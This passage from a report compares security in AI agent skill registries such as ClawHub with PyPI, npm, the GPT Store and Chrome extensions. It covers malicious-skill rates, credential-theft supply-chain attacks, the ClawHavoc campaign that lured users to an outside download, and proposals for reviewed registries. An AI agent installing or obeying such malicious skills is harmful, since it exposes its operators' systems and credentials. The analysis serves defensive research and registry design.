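| Liu and colleagues | Skills that did something harmful, in one month's snapshot | 0.16% | This is the rate for skills |
| Shen and colleagues | GPTs that advertised a forbidden use | 0.27% | No, most served their users |
| Moreno and colleagues | Extensions that Google labelled malware, over four years | 1.5% | Only loosely |
| *MalGuard* | Malicious uploads to PyPI, over 39 days | 0.18% | Roughly, but probably includes updates |
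| *One Detector Fits All* | Malicious uploads to PyPI, over 37 days | 0.10% | Roughly, for the same reason |

Totals without a denominator are even less useful. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) cites just over 10,000 malicious packages found by the security company ReversingLabs, while SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025* cites 454,600 from another company, Sonatype. A single account uploaded more than 150,000 packages, so much of the difference may come from how each company counts mass uploads.

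Scanning seems to be easier on PyPI. The detector in *One Detector Fits All* raised only about two false alarms a day, and more than half of its alarms were right, compared with only one in 190 in the earlier example of a skill registry. Python packages consist mainly of code, so the detector doesn't have to classify English instructions as legitimate or not.

PyPI also acts quickly once someone reports malware, handling 66% of reports within four hours in 2025 and 92% within a day. Google's delays look much longer, but Moreno and colleagues measured them from publication rather than from a report. Measured from publication, PyPI can be slow too. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads.

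Some of the worst recent attacks on npm came through packages that people already trusted. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructs 12 incidents on npm and PyPI between 2018 and 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to release malicious versions of existing packages. The Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm this way in 2025. GitHub, which runs npm, reports in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* that it removed more than 500 packages in response. Unit 42 reports that on 1 June 2026 another attacker compromised at least 32 packages published under Red Hat's name, bypassing code review.

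Reviewing new publishers wouldn't prevent such attacks. Since May 2026, npm has offered a feature that holds a release until a maintainer approves it with a second login step. Private DevOps explains that someone with a stolen publishing token can queue a release but can't approve it. ClawHub could add the same feature without reviewing any skills, though it would only help against stolen accounts, not dishonest publishers.

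### The case for openness

Outsiders can check an open registry. Xiong and Zhang could measure how badly ClawHub's scanners disagreed because they could download the skills and the scan results. Lakera, a security company, collected 4,310 skills, examined 221 closely and put its findings on a public dashboard. Shen's team had a much harder time studying the GPT Store because its front page showed only about 200 GPTs and OpenAI hid the builders' instructions, which are the part of a GPT most like a SKILL.md file.

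But a store can review plugins and still let outsiders inspect them. Moreno's team downloaded most of the extension files from Google's store. Open registries can also become less transparent, as ClawHub did when it withdrew its public Git history and the text of users' comments.

PyPI credits its malware response partly to "the vigilance of our community". Public code lets users find a problem and often fix it themselves, which they can't do with a GPT whose instructions they can't read. But it doesn't guarantee that they will find the problem quickly, since the code of the malware that stole Amazon credentials was public for more than three and a half years.

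Open code also lets people build safer versions when they dislike the original's defaults. Nvidia added its own security layer to OpenClaw, and NanoClaw offers containers by default. A company that wants stronger isolation doesn't have to wait for OpenClaw's maintainers to agree, but these products don't protect anyone who keeps OpenClaw's standard settings.

### The case against

The strongest argument against openness is that nobody can recall copies. After the Paperclip campaign, Zenity Labs had to warn users to delete the malicious skills themselves. Code registries have the same problem. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found more than 4,500 malicious packages in major PyPI mirrors, which are copies of the registry that other organisations run. By contrast, Google can remotely disable Chrome extensions that it labels as malware. An open framework could also check plugins against a ban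 list and disable any matches, but operators could remove the check, and modified copies of the framework might not include it.

Open registries also depend on very few people. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI has one full-time safety engineer, who works with a handful of volunteer administrators and outside reporters. They deal with reports quickly but couldn't read all of the 8,000 to 24,000 new projects that arrive each month.

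The third argument is that anyone can remove a safeguard from open code. Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept this limit in their proposal for agent identifiers. Defenders therefore have good reason not to rely on the framework to stop a determined attacker. But the argument gives little reason to close a plugin registry, because attackers can write their own skills, as GTG-20006 did.

### Open framework, reviewed registry

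A compromise would be to keep the framework open but review what goes into its registry. Lakera calls the current marketplace "permissive by design" and wants mandatory security reviews, signatures and explicit permission prompts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a less demanding version, in which a registry scans every skill and holds back those with critical findings until a person has reviewed them.

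In their February scan, this would have held back 534 skills, which would have taken 89 hours to check at ten minutes each. It would probably have stopped much of ClawHavoc, because the scanner looked for the kind of suspicious download the campaign relied on. The researchers report that their critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills. But they had found those skills by checking what the scanner flagged, so the test favours the scanner. Snyk's scanner did worse in Guo and colleagues' independent test.

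Several reviewed or scanned collections already exist. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) lists Nvidia's catalogue of verified skills and Tessl's registry, which Snyk scans. Holzbauer and colleagues report that SkillsDirectory moderates submissions and scans them with fixed rules. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many malicious skills get past any of these checks. Liu and colleagues left official curated collections out of their study, so their 0.16% can't serve as a comparison.

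The closest thing to evidence on this question is Snyk's clean scan of the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think the result is consistent with community curation, but warn that skills.sh is difficult to compare with ClawHub because they didn't scan the rest of skills.sh. The 100 skills were also selected by popularity rather than by a reviewer.

A reviewed registry would have to check updates as well as new skills, or it would repeat Google's mistake with Clean Master. *Scan Before You Install* proposes a common marketplace, run by a neutral party, that would scan each published version by the same criteria and show users the findings. Users wouldn't have to consult several catalogues, but these scans wouldn't show whether two skills that are safe separately are dangerous together. The paper therefore also proposes checking all the installed skills as a set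 and adding controls that apply while the agent runs.

How a registry describes its checks also matters. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recommends mandatory review but warns that a registry overstates its checks if it presents skills as vetted when it has only scanned them. An operator who sees "verified" may reasonably assume that someone has read the instructions, and turn off the approval prompts that would have caught a harmful one.

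OpenClaw could make a reviewed collection its default source and still let operators install skills from elsewhere. Beginners would get some protection without changing a setting, and amateurs could still share their work. But attackers would have a reason to lure users outside the reviewed collection, much as the attackers behind ClawHavoc persuaded users to download a "required" program from another site.
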